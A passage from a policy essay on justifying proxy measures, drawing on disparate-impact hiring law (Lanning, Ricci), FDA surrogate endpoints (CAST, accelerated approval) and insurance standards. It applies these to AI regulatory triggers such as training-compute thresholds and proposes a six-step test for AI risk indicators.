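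The same standards address this weakness by requiring a stronger link to the job when a test unfairly excludes more people. A weak predictor may be acceptable if it excludes few people unfairly, but officials should closely review the use of a test with a large adverse impact if a large study finds a low correlation. The actuarial standard for insurance does not require stronger evidence when the harm is greater.

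**Content validity** means that the test is a representative sample of the work. The city would analyse the job, show that dispatchers spend much of their shift taking down details from callers, and check that the recordings are as fast, noisy and distressing as real calls. It would not need data on later job performance. Under the *Technical standards for content validity studies*, this approach does not suit tests of general traits such as intelligence or judgment, because a test cannot sample a trait the way it samples work.

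**Construct validity** means that the test measures an underlying characteristic that matters for the job. If the city says its test measures attention under stress, it must show that the test does so and that dispatchers need this ability. The *Technical standards for construct validity studies* warn employers that this is an "extensive and arduous effort" involving a series of studies, some of them criterion-related. Anyone who uses an AI benchmark to measure "reasoning" is also claiming that a test measures an underlying characteristic.

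The three approaches need different data. A criterion study needs data on outcomes, so it is hard to carry out for AI catastrophes that have not happened. A content study needs only a good description of the dangerous task and a test that resembles it. It is therefore more practical for capability evaluations, but it offers little help with training compute, because compute is not a sample of anything a model does.

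### Justifying the cut-off as well as the test

A valid test can still have an unjustified cut-off. Under the Guidelines' *General standards for validity studies*, employers should normally set cut-offs at a level that is reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency in the workforce. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide how strictly to apply this idea in *Lanning*, a case about a running test for Philadelphia's transit police.

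The Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA) wanted fitter officers and hired a consultant, Paul Davis, in 1991. He rode the trains with officers for about twenty hours over two days and then questioned twenty experienced officers, who thought it reasonable to expect an officer to run a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. Davis rejected this as too easy and recommended that applicants run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which he calculated required an aerobic capacity of 42.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. According to a Justice Department brief quoted by JurisPro, a directory of expert witnesses, the officers' estimate corresponded to a capacity of about 33.5, enough to run 1.5 miles in 15 minutes and 40 seconds.

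In 1993 and 1996, 55.6 percent of male applicants passed the run, compared with 6.7 percent of women, a ratio of 0.12. SEPTA conceded the disparate impact, so the dispute was about business necessity. SEPTA's statisticians had found that officers with higher aerobic capacity made more arrests and won more commendations, and the trial judge accepted this as sufficient proof of business necessity.

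In 1999, the Third Circuit reversed the judgment because the trial judge had applied the wrong standard. It held that a discriminatory cut-off must measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. A correlation between fitness and arrests does not establish that minimum. FindLaw's *What defines business necessity in the discrimination context* points out that if more fitness is always better, the same argument would justify a standard that excluded virtually all women.

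SEPTA's own records also raised doubts about the cutoff. Many serving officers had failed the test. SEPTA had promoted and commended some of them, and it had never checked whether their fitness had harmed its work. One woman, hired by mistake after she failed the run, was repeatedly nominated for officer of the year and became one of SEPTA's two defensive tactics instructors.

The case went back to the trial judge, who ruled for SEPTA again after a five-day hearing. The Third Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002). The most important evidence was a study of performance on 12 job standards. People who passed the run had success rates of 70 to 90 percent on these standards, compared with 5 to 20 percent for those who failed.

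The claimants argued that a cut-off is not a minimum if some people below it can do the job. The majority answered that, by this reasoning, a test would be too strict even if those who failed it had only a 1 percent chance of doing the job successfully. It interpreted "minimum qualifications necessary" as "likely to be able to do the job". It also gave weight to public safety, because officers patrolled alone and sometimes had to run several blocks to help a colleague, and noted that nearly all the women who trained could pass after a moderate amount of it.

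In dissent, Judge McKee argued that SEPTA's claims about public safety were conjecture. He gave more weight to the officers who had failed the standard with no demonstrable effect on safety, and to the woman hired by mistake.

The study is good evidence that fitness matters, but weaker evidence for the specific cut-off. It compared everyone above the cut-off with everyone below it, and people just below may perform much better than the average for everyone below. Suppose that of every 100 people who miss the cut-off, 20 are near misses with a 60 percent success rate and the other 80 have a 5 percent success rate. The average is 16 percent, which is within the range the court found unacceptable, yet a slightly lower cut-off would admit 20 people who are more likely than not to succeed. To justify a specific number, an employer needs results for people just above and just below it. A legislature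 choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP needs the same kind of comparison, since a difference between very large and very small models would support either number.

### The search for a less burdensome alternative

An employer that proves business necessity can still lose at the third stage if another practice would serve its needs with less discriminatory impact. In *Lanning*, the Third Circuit suggested that SEPTA could drop the run as a hiring requirement and reward serving officers for getting fitter, or validate a cut-off at the true minimum and reward fitness above it. Either option would pursue the same goal while turning away fewer applicants.

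Sometimes the better alternative is to measure the quality itself. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a prison system defended minimum heights and weights for guards by arguing that guards need strength. The Supreme Court replied that if strength matters, the prison could adopt and validate a test of strength. Training compute is a proxy for dangerous capabilities, much as height and weight were for strength. A legislator who relies on compute because nobody can measure the capability should have to reconsider when a good capability test exists.

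The claimant has to prove that an alternative exists, but the employer usually has the data needed to find one. The Guidelines reduce this imbalance by telling employers to look for suitable alternatives in any validity study and to choose the one with the least adverse impact among about equally valid procedures. Justice McLachlin's dissent in *Zurich* would have gone further by shifting the burden of proof to the insurer.

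The Office of Legal Counsel reads the law to require that an alternative work as well as the employer's criterion, taking cost into account, and the employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. This standard would protect existing measures, because newer ones nearly always have less evidence behind them. For an AI trigger, the equivalent question is whether another indicator would catch as many dangerous models while burdening fewer developers of harmless models, at a cost that regulators and companies could afford. If the answer must be beyond reasonable debate, compute thresholds will probably stay in place for a long time.

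### The main criticism, and the defence

Critics argue that disparate-impact law pushes employers to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made this argument in its opinion of 9 June 2026. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group unevenly. If proving necessity is expensive and uncertain, an employer's safest course is to adjust its decisions until the results look balanced across groups, which means taking race into account. The office argues that the Constitution forbids the government from pressuring employers to do this.

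Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than other candidates, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

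The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent to discriminate. An employer would only need to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job related. On this view, *Griggs* probably involved intentional discrimination, because Duke Power introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect.

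The office also objects to the burden of validation. It counts 34 items that the Guidelines treat as essential for documenting a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who calls the requirements "incomprehensible" to the typical employer.

Defenders of the doctrine reply that an irrelevant requirement keeps qualified people out of jobs whatever the employer's motive. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues for keeping the doctrine and says civil rights law should test whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Many employers now use AI to screen applicants, and these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, so searching for hidden intent would be of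 little use.

The history of the 1991 act also supports the defenders' reading of business necessity. Congress passed the act to undo the lenient standard in *Wards Cove*, and even under that standard an insubstantial justification was not enough. The office's "rational, convenient, or helpful" test looks at least as lenient as the standard Congress rejected.

The constitutional argument concerns race, so it does not apply to compute thresholds. The objection about cost does apply, since a regulator that had to complete 34 items before changing a threshold might keep an outdated one. But the office's test would do little to help judge an AI indicator, because compute, parameter count and a developer's budget all have some plausible connection to danger and would all pass.

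### Where the law stands in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law to the extent that it imposes such liability. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that the order also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose it. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal funds.

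More changes followed the June 2026 opinion. In July, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports on workers' race and sex that large employers have filed since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Without these reports, outsiders would find it harder to notice a disparity. At the end of that month, the OPM, which oversees federal hiring, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

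The EEOC also plans to rescind the Guidelines themselves. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

Title VII remains in force, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins emphasizes that private claimants and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts that hear these claims, though judges may find its arguments persuasive. The firm also notes that rescinding the Guidelines would remove a safe harbor for employers, who can now defend a test by showing that they validated it as the Guidelines require. Without that protection, employers would still have to prove business necessity in court, but with no agreed federal standard for doing so.

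## How drug regulators accept a substitute for patient benefit

A drug trial that counts strokes or deaths can take years and require thousands of patients, and people with an aggressive cancer may die before it ends. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore approves some drugs because they shrink tumours or improve a blood measure, before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer.

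Drug regulators use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a measure that takes the place of a clinical outcome, which directly measures how patients feel, function or survive. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency relied on surrogates for 45 percent of the new drugs it approved between 2010 and 2012.

On 5 November 2026, for example, the FDA approved a combination of amivantamab and hyaluronidase for head and neck cancer that had returned or spread and had worsened after chemotherapy and immunotherapy. In the supporting trial of 102 patients, tumours responded in 42 percent and were no longer visible in 15 percent (Kandel, *FDA Approves Amivantamab and Hyaluronidase for Metastatic HNSCC*, 2026). More than half of the responses lasted over six months. These results show that the drug acts on tumours, but not that it extends life. The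 approval is therefore provisional, and a larger trial is under way to check whether patients benefit (OncLive, *November Roundup of FDA Approvals in Oncology*, 2026).

### Three grades of evidence

The FDA grades surrogates by the strength of the evidence that they predict a benefit to patients, and the grade determines what kind of approval a surrogate can support.

| Grade | Evidence | What it can support |
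|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Researchers are still evaluating whether it predicts benefit | No approval yet |
| Reasonably likely | A strong biological or epidemiological rationale, but too few clinical data for validation | Accelerated approval, with a duty to confirm the benefit |
| Validated | A clear mechanism, and clinical data giving strong evidence that changing the surrogate predicts a specific benefit | Traditional approval |

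Blood pressure is a validated surrogate for stroke. Many trials of different drugs showed that lowering systolic pressure reduces the risk of stroke, so a company can now test a new blood-pressure drug without waiting to count strokes.

The middle grade is for patients who cannot wait for that much evidence. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the HIV/AIDS crisis, for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening conditions. The statute requires that a drug affect a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", as quoted in the FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). The agency must also consider how severe, rare or widespread the condition is and whether patients have other treatments.

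American drug law lets a regulator act on incomplete evidence but requires the missing evidence to be gathered later. The AI Act's recital on "strong predictors" has no comparable category for incomplete evidence, though a legislature could adopt an AI trigger provisionally in much the same way.

The FDA also accepts a surrogate only for a stated context of use. Each entry in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* specifies the disease, the patients, the type of approval and how the drug works. Tumour shrinkage may be acceptable for one cancer and not another. A company that wants to use a new surrogate can meet the agency early, present preliminary results and learn what evidence is missing. A regulator assessing an AI indicator would similarly ask which models, risk and legal duty the evidence covers.

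### The heart drugs that improved the surrogate and killed patients

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that could suppress the extra beats. It seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent deaths too.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. Investigators at 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. They first gave patients the drugs openly to identify those whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. They then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. In April 1989 they stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide,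 because too many people taking them had died.

The final analysis covered an average of ten months of follow-up. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* gives the totals in the last row.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

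Patients on the drugs were 2.4 times as likely to die. The investigators had selected these patients because the drugs suppressed their extra heartbeats, so survival worsened even though the surrogate improved. They could not explain the extra deaths. They kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial early, also because of excess deaths.

Extra heartbeats did identify patients at higher risk, but it was a mistake to infer that removing the beats would remove the risk. A similar mistake is possible when a developer cuts its training compute to stay below a legal threshold, because this lowers the indicator without necessarily making the model safer.

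### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, while CAST was still running, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, quotes the definition in full. Put simply, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

Statisticians usually turn this definition into four conditions. The treatment affects the surrogate, the treatment affects the true outcome, the surrogate predicts the true outcome, and the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. The last condition is much the hardest to meet. If the outcome is death, it says that

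λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S).

Here λ is the hazard, the rate at which patients still alive at time t die. S is the patient's surrogate measurements up to that time, and Z is the treatment. The equation means that patients with the same surrogate measurements have the same risk of death, whichever treatment they received.

Suppose a drug lowers the level of a blood marker, and patients with low levels tend to live longer. If the drug also damages the liver, treated patients will die more often than untreated patients with the same marker level. The two sides of the equation will differ because the marker captures only one of the ways the drug affects survival. Pretraining loss, which measures how well an AI model predicts text after its first stage of training, would have the same weakness if later training made the model more dangerous.

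Prentice's definition shaped later work, but his criteria are hard to use. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement that a surrogate capture the whole treatment effect very high and probably unrealistic. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that the requirement is also difficult to test in a single trial, because one trial rarely has enough patients. The analyst has to show that no treatment effect remains after accounting for the surrogate, and a small trial can easily miss a remaining effect.

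*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* also notes that the surrogate and the outcome may have a common cause. Frail patients, for example, may have worse markers and die sooner. Randomization makes the two groups similar at the start of a trial, but it does not make patients with the same marker similar after the treatment has changed some of the markers. A surrogate can therefore satisfy the equation without being part of how the drug works. In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse, as happened in CAST.

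### Correlation across patients and across trials

Statisticians responded to these problems by pooling many trials, which lets them separate two relationships that people often confuse. One is whether patients with better surrogate values live longer, which a doctor needs to know to estimate a patient's outlook. A regulator predicting what a new drug will do needs to know whether, across trials, drugs that improve the surrogate more also extend life more.

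To measure the relationship across trials, statisticians plot each trial as a point, with the drug's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true outcome on the other, and fit a straight line to the points. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the line accounts for. It is 1 if the surrogate predicts those effects perfectly and 0 if it does not predict them.

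Here is an invented example with five drugs, each tested in a separate trial. For simplicity, every control group has the same results, and the trials are so large that chance does not affect the outcomes.

| Group | Patients with a low marker | Deaths among patients with a low marker | Deaths among patients with a high marker | All deaths | Deaths prevented per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
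| Control | 40% | 10% | 85% | 55% | – |
| Drug A | 44% | 11% | 86% | 53% | 2 |
| Drug B | 48% | 17% | 92% | 56% | −1 |
| Drug C | 52% | 13% | 88% | 49% | 6 |
| Drug D | 56% | 24% | 99% | 57% | −2 |
| Drug E | 60% | 20% | 95% | 50% | 5 |

In every group, patients with a high marker are 75 percentage points more likely to die than other patients, and the correlation between a high marker and death is about 0.75. A researcher who studied any one of these groups would probably recommend the marker.

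Across trials, it is nearly useless. Compared with the control group, the drugs increase the share of patients with a low marker by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 points, but prevent 2, −1, 6, −2 and 5 deaths per 100 patients. To calculate R², we take each figure's distance from its average. The products of the paired distances add up to 20, and the squared distances add up to 160 for the marker and 50 for deaths. This gives

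trial-level R² = 20² / (160 × 50) = 0.05.

Drug D shows why. It improves the marker but raises the overall death rate from 55 to 57 percent, because it adds 14 points to the death rate among patients with either marker result. If the marker captured the drug's whole effect, patients with a given marker result would die at the same rate as control patients with that result, and the overall death rate would fall to 43 percent.

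Regulators also need to know the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which statisticians can predict, usually with 95 percent confidence, that a new drug will improve the true outcome at least slightly. The example has no such threshold. If a sixth drug improved the marker by 20 points, the 95 percent prediction interval would range from 13 extra deaths per 100 patients to 19 fewer, and predictions for larger improvements would be even less certain.

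Suppose the five drugs had instead prevented 3, 5, 10, 12 and 15 deaths per 100 patients. The trial-level R² would be 0.98 and the threshold effect about 4.5 points, so a regulator could expect a new drug that improved the marker by 5 points to save some lives. This prediction would still assume that the new drug resembles the earlier ones. A drug that worked by a different mechanism might cause harm that none of the five trials could have revealed.

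The FDA's approval of eteplirsen (Exondys 51) shows how much the size of a drug's effect on a surrogate can matter. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which boys cannot make useful amounts of the muscle protein dystrophin. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), the case for dystrophin as a surrogate came from a milder disease, in which patients typically have 10 to 50 percent of the normal level. Key FDA staff thought a drug would need to reach at least 10 percent. Eteplirsen produced less than 1 percent and did not improve how far patients could walk in six minutes, but the FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2016 despite sharp internal disagreement. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

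### What confirmatory trials found for cancer drugs

Accelerated approval requires companies to confirm afterwards that the drug benefits patients, so the program has produced an unusually good record of how often surrogates judged "reasonably likely" to predict benefit do predict it. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between December 1992 and December 2021, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. Most early approvals were for infectious diseases, but cancer accounted for 83 percent in the last ten years of that period.

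In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed every cancer approval granted through the pathway from 2013 to 2017. Counting each use of a drug separately gave them 46 uses with more than five years of follow-up.

| Outcome for the 46 uses | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *What confirmatory trials showed* | | |
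| Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |
| Neither | 19 | 41% |
| No result yet | 7 | 15% |
| *What happened to the approval* | | |
| The FDA converted it to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still provisional | 7 | 15% |

The FDA converted 29 of these approvals, although evidence that patients lived longer or better existed for only 20 uses. At least nine conversions therefore lacked that evidence, so the share of approvals that a regulator converts is a poor measure of how often its surrogate correctly predicted patient benefit.

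This is partly because companies can confirm one surrogate with another. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions to regular approval among cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2023. Only 19 relied on overall survival, while 21 relied on progression-free survival, meaning the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and seven on tumour response. The FDA granted the remaining conversion despite a negative confirmatory trial. In 30 of the 48 cases, the regular approval also covered a different use from the original one, such as an earlier stage of treatment, so the trial did not always test the surrogate in the patients for whom the FDA had first accepted it.

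These figures may understate how many of the drugs work. Patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their disease progresses, which makes a real survival benefit harder to detect. But a longer record shows similar results. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials for approvals granted since 1992 and found a significant survival benefit in 34. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

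Many surrogates are never tested in a confirmatory trial because regular approval, unlike accelerated approval, doesn't require one. In July 2026, RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* described a study of two decades of cancer approvals. Most were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses based on surrogate endpoints, so no one is required to check whether those surrogates correctly predicted patient benefit.

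### Aducanumab, and a surrogate used after direct evidence

Accelerated approval assumes that direct evidence of benefit is not yet available. The FDA's most criticized use of the pathway was for Biogen's aducanumab (Aduhelm), which clears deposits of a protein called beta-amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. But Biogen had already tested whether the drug slowed patients' decline, and the FDA's outside advisers voted against approving it on that evidence.

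In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval anyway, judging that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Three advisers resigned, and two committees of the House of Representatives investigated. Their report raised the possibility that the agency had used the pathway to get around the weak clinical results. Biogen initially priced the drug at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, then said it would pay for such antibodies only under a scheme that required more evidence, because it doubted that removing amyloid helped patients. Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024.

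The better argument from the FDA's critics was that, even if amyloid was a good surrogate, the agency should not use a surrogate to approve a drug after disappointing direct evidence. Interviewees in Kaltenboeck and colleagues' 2026 review listed this "salvage option" among the signs that an accelerated approval would turn out badly, along with a small effect on the surrogate and a poorly designed confirmatory trial.

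### The duty to confirm, and what happens after failure

A company whose drug receives accelerated approval must run further trials, called confirmatory trials, to verify the benefit. The FDA has long had the power to withdraw a drug if its manufacturer fails to conduct those trials with due diligence, as FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) explains. For years the threat of withdrawal did not keep many trials on schedule. In 2022 a federal inspector general found that, of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that had missed their original completion dates.

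A company that already sells its drug has little commercial reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales. Recruiting patients can also be hard, because few people want to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo when a doctor can prescribe them the drug.

Congress addressed both problems in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, companies must report progress about every 180 days, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA says it will generally treat a trial as under way if it has a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans make timely completion likely, and enrolment has begun. The FDA may make exceptions, such as for very rare diseases or an infection that has not yet broken out.

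In a separate draft issued in December 2024, the agency says it will not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial is not feasible (RAPS). This rule would be hard to apply to AI because nobody can run a trial in which the outcome is an AI catastrophe, whereas a drug company can count deaths among cancer patients within a few years. Drug companies also pay for confirmatory trials because they could otherwise lose a product, but no one loses anything if a compute threshold remains unvalidated.

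Withdrawals have become more common. The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals granted through the pathway between 1999 and 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since, by Kaltenboeck and colleagues' count. Most companies give way when the agency asks. Only three have formally contested a withdrawal:

| Drug | Use | Time from the FDA's proposal to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Avastin | Breast cancer | 11 months |
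| Makena | Preventing premature birth | 30 months |
| Pepaxto | Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | 7 months, under the new procedure |

Avastin also shows that a surrogate such as tumour growth can capture a drug's effect on the cancer but miss its other effects on the patient. The FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth, but four later trials failed to confirm a benefit. It did not extend survival, partly because the treatment itself killed some patients.

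The FDA does not always act on a failed trial. In June 2023 it gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for boys aged four and five who could walk. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal, but in June 2024 the agency still converted this to full approval and also approved the drug for older patients, including those who could not walk, against the advice of three review teams (Anbil 2026, *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*). In mid-2025, after two patients who could not walk had died of liver failure, the FDA asked Sarepta to suspend distribution. That November it restricted the drug to patients who can walk and added its most serious type of warning.

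By May 2026 the FDA had not issued final guidance on the 2022 reform, according to Anbil. The statute already applies, but the draft guidance binds neither the agency nor companies. The agency also continues to make difficult exceptions. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to elamipretide (Forzinity) for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, using knee strength as the surrogate. The company had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive only on approval, so it could not easily have started the trial first.

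### Early access and stricter proof

Supporters of early access point to people who would otherwise have died waiting. The pathway sped up access to the first effective HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck says the pathway made its cancer drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda) available about three years sooner.

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both sides of the trade-off. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and estimated how much early access benefited about 179,000 Medicare patients. They combined survival results from trials with data on how many patients took each drug and what Medicare paid.

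Early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022 and cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life added. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the benefit. Forty-five percent of patients received a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17 percent received one for a use that later lost its approval.

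Advocates of stricter proof can cite the same study. Most patients took on the side effects of a new drug without any demonstrated gain in survival, and Medicare paid as if the drugs worked. A safety board watches the results of a confirmatory trial and can stop it, but patients who get the drug from their own doctor have no such board. Naci and colleagues also note that the surrogates in most cancer trials are only weakly to moderately associated with survival or quality of life.

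Much of the disagreement is about whether regulators could have picked out the few very successful drugs in advance. If so, a stricter standard would preserve most of the benefit and spare many patients an ineffective treatment. Otherwise, it would have delayed those three drugs too, along with up to two-thirds of the gain. Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees thought a large effect on the surrogate was one of the better signs of later success, which suggests that regulators can partly tell in advance which drugs will succeed. None of them wanted to let companies sell drugs on proof of safety alone. They expected that insurers would then refuse to pay and that companies would have little reason to find out whether their drugs worked.

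## A procedure for judging an AI risk indicator

Insurers, employers and drug companies all have to justify stand-in measures, but each field guards against different mistakes. A person drafting or challenging an AI trigger can combine their tests into six steps:

1. Name the target risk and the duty (from drug approval, where the FDA accepts a surrogate only for a stated use).
2. Show that different parties measure the indicator alike (from insurance).
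3. Show that the indicator is associated with the risk, and how uncertain the association is (from insurance and hiring law).
4. Show that the association holds once developers respond to the rule (from drug approval).
5. Compare the indicator with less burdensome alternatives (from discrimination law).
6. Estimate the errors at the cut-off (from discrimination law).

This is an original synthesis. No legislature, court or standards body has adopted it, and the pass marks suggested below are proposals.

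### Naming the risk and measuring the indicator

A statute passes the first step if an outsider could read it and decide whether a given event is the harm it targets. California's definition of catastrophic risk comes close because people can count deaths and dollars, but it doesn't state how probable the event must be. A statute fails if it uses one number to measure several different risks, because evidence about one risk is not evidence about the others.

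Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, go further and propose stating the acceptable risk as a number. They borrow the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. A public authority would first choose the acceptable failure probability, which is a value judgment, and engineers would then test whether a system meets it. Levy and Perl say no major AI framework has set such a figure. Separating the value judgment from the measurement seems right for any indicator. Their statistical method applies more narrowly, because it covers failures from random variation in a system's inputs but not malicious attacks. California's law, by contrast, is largely about weapons, crime and loss of control.

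The second step is to check that two competent parties who apply the same written method to the same model would nearly always place it on the same side of the cut-off. Small errors matter only near the cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 10^26 FLOP and estimates of training compute have a standard deviation of 10 percent, a developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would have about an 18 percent chance of an estimate below the cut-off, while a developer that used 2 × 10^26 would have almost none.

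Some indicators cannot be checked against an independent true value. The D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court, dealt with this problem in a case about tests that use live organisms to measure the toxicity of wastewater. The court observed that toxicity was "both measured and defined" by the tests, so nobody could calibrate them as they would an instrument. The court did not conclude that the tests were inaccurate. Accuracy combines bias with precision, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could still check precision by comparing the results of repeated tests.

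Similarly, no instrument measures a model's true level of danger, but a regulator can at least require capability evaluations to give repeatable results. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after minor changes in phrasing. An evaluation that unstable would fail this step for any model near the cut-off.

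### Showing that the indicator tracks the risk

An indicator passes the third step if, among the models a law might plausibly cover, higher values are associated with more of the target risk. The range of plausible strengths for this association should exclude zero, and the association should remain after the analyst adjusts for what officials already know, such as the model's release date. The indicator fails if the association appears only in comparisons between small, old models and huge, new ones.

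The trouble is that AI catastrophes have left almost no record. Suppose 30 models above a threshold and 300 below it have each been in use for two years without a catastrophe. That makes 60 model-years above the line and 600 below it. If each model has a yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in n model-years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

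p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The upper limit on the risk is about 4.9 percent a year for models above the threshold and 0.5 percent for those below. The limit is higher for the larger models only because there are fewer of them, so the difference is not evidence that they are ten times as dangerous. The record is also consistent with a risk of zero in both groups.

The drafter therefore has to split the claim in two. The first part connects the indicator to something observable now, such as success on a dangerous task or involvement in a lesser incident. The second part connects that observation to a catastrophe. It depends on expert analysis of how an attack or accident would unfold, much as an employer's content study depends on an analysis of the job. The drafter should state the uncertainty of each part separately, because a precise correlation between compute and test scores can otherwise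 hide guesswork about whether high scores lead to harm.

### Checking what happens when developers respond

A motor insurer can use credit scores without knowing why they predict claims, partly because few people reorganize their finances to get cheaper car insurance. Similarly, an AI risk indicator only needs to predict risk if developers cannot change the indicator without changing the risk. If they can, it must meet the stricter test for surrogate endpoints, which requires that a change in the measure bring about a change in the outcome.

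Suppose a law covers 20 of 100 models, and 12 of those 20 are dangerous. Ten developers then find more efficient training methods that put their models just below the law's cut-off. Six of those ten models are as dangerous as they would have been above it.

| | Dangerous models above the cut-off | Dangerous models below the cut-off | Share of dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before developers respond | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 75% |
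| After they respond | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 90 (11%) | 38% |

Models above the cut-off are still more than five times as likely to be dangerous as models below it. A regulator who looked only at that comparison would probably keep the trigger, although it now misses most of the dangerous models. If the six models whose compute fell below the cut-off had also lost their dangerous abilities, the law would have succeeded.

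Before a rule takes effect, nobody has data on how developers will respond to it, so a regulator could pay engineers to try to build a model that keeps the dangerous ability but stays below the indicator's cut-off. The indicator fails if they succeed for less than developers would pay to avoid the legal obligation. An indicator that triggers only a light obligation, such as filing a form, passes more easily because hardly any developer would redesign a training run to avoid it.

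### Alternatives, and errors near the cut-off

At the fifth step, the drafter should identify the realistic alternatives to the indicator, including a direct test of the dangerous capability, and show that none would work about as well with less burden. Hiring law makes the challenger prove that a better alternative exists, but that rule would work poorly here because a small developer cannot inspect its competitors' models. The regulator is better placed to compare the alternatives, provided it can require large developers to hand over their test results.

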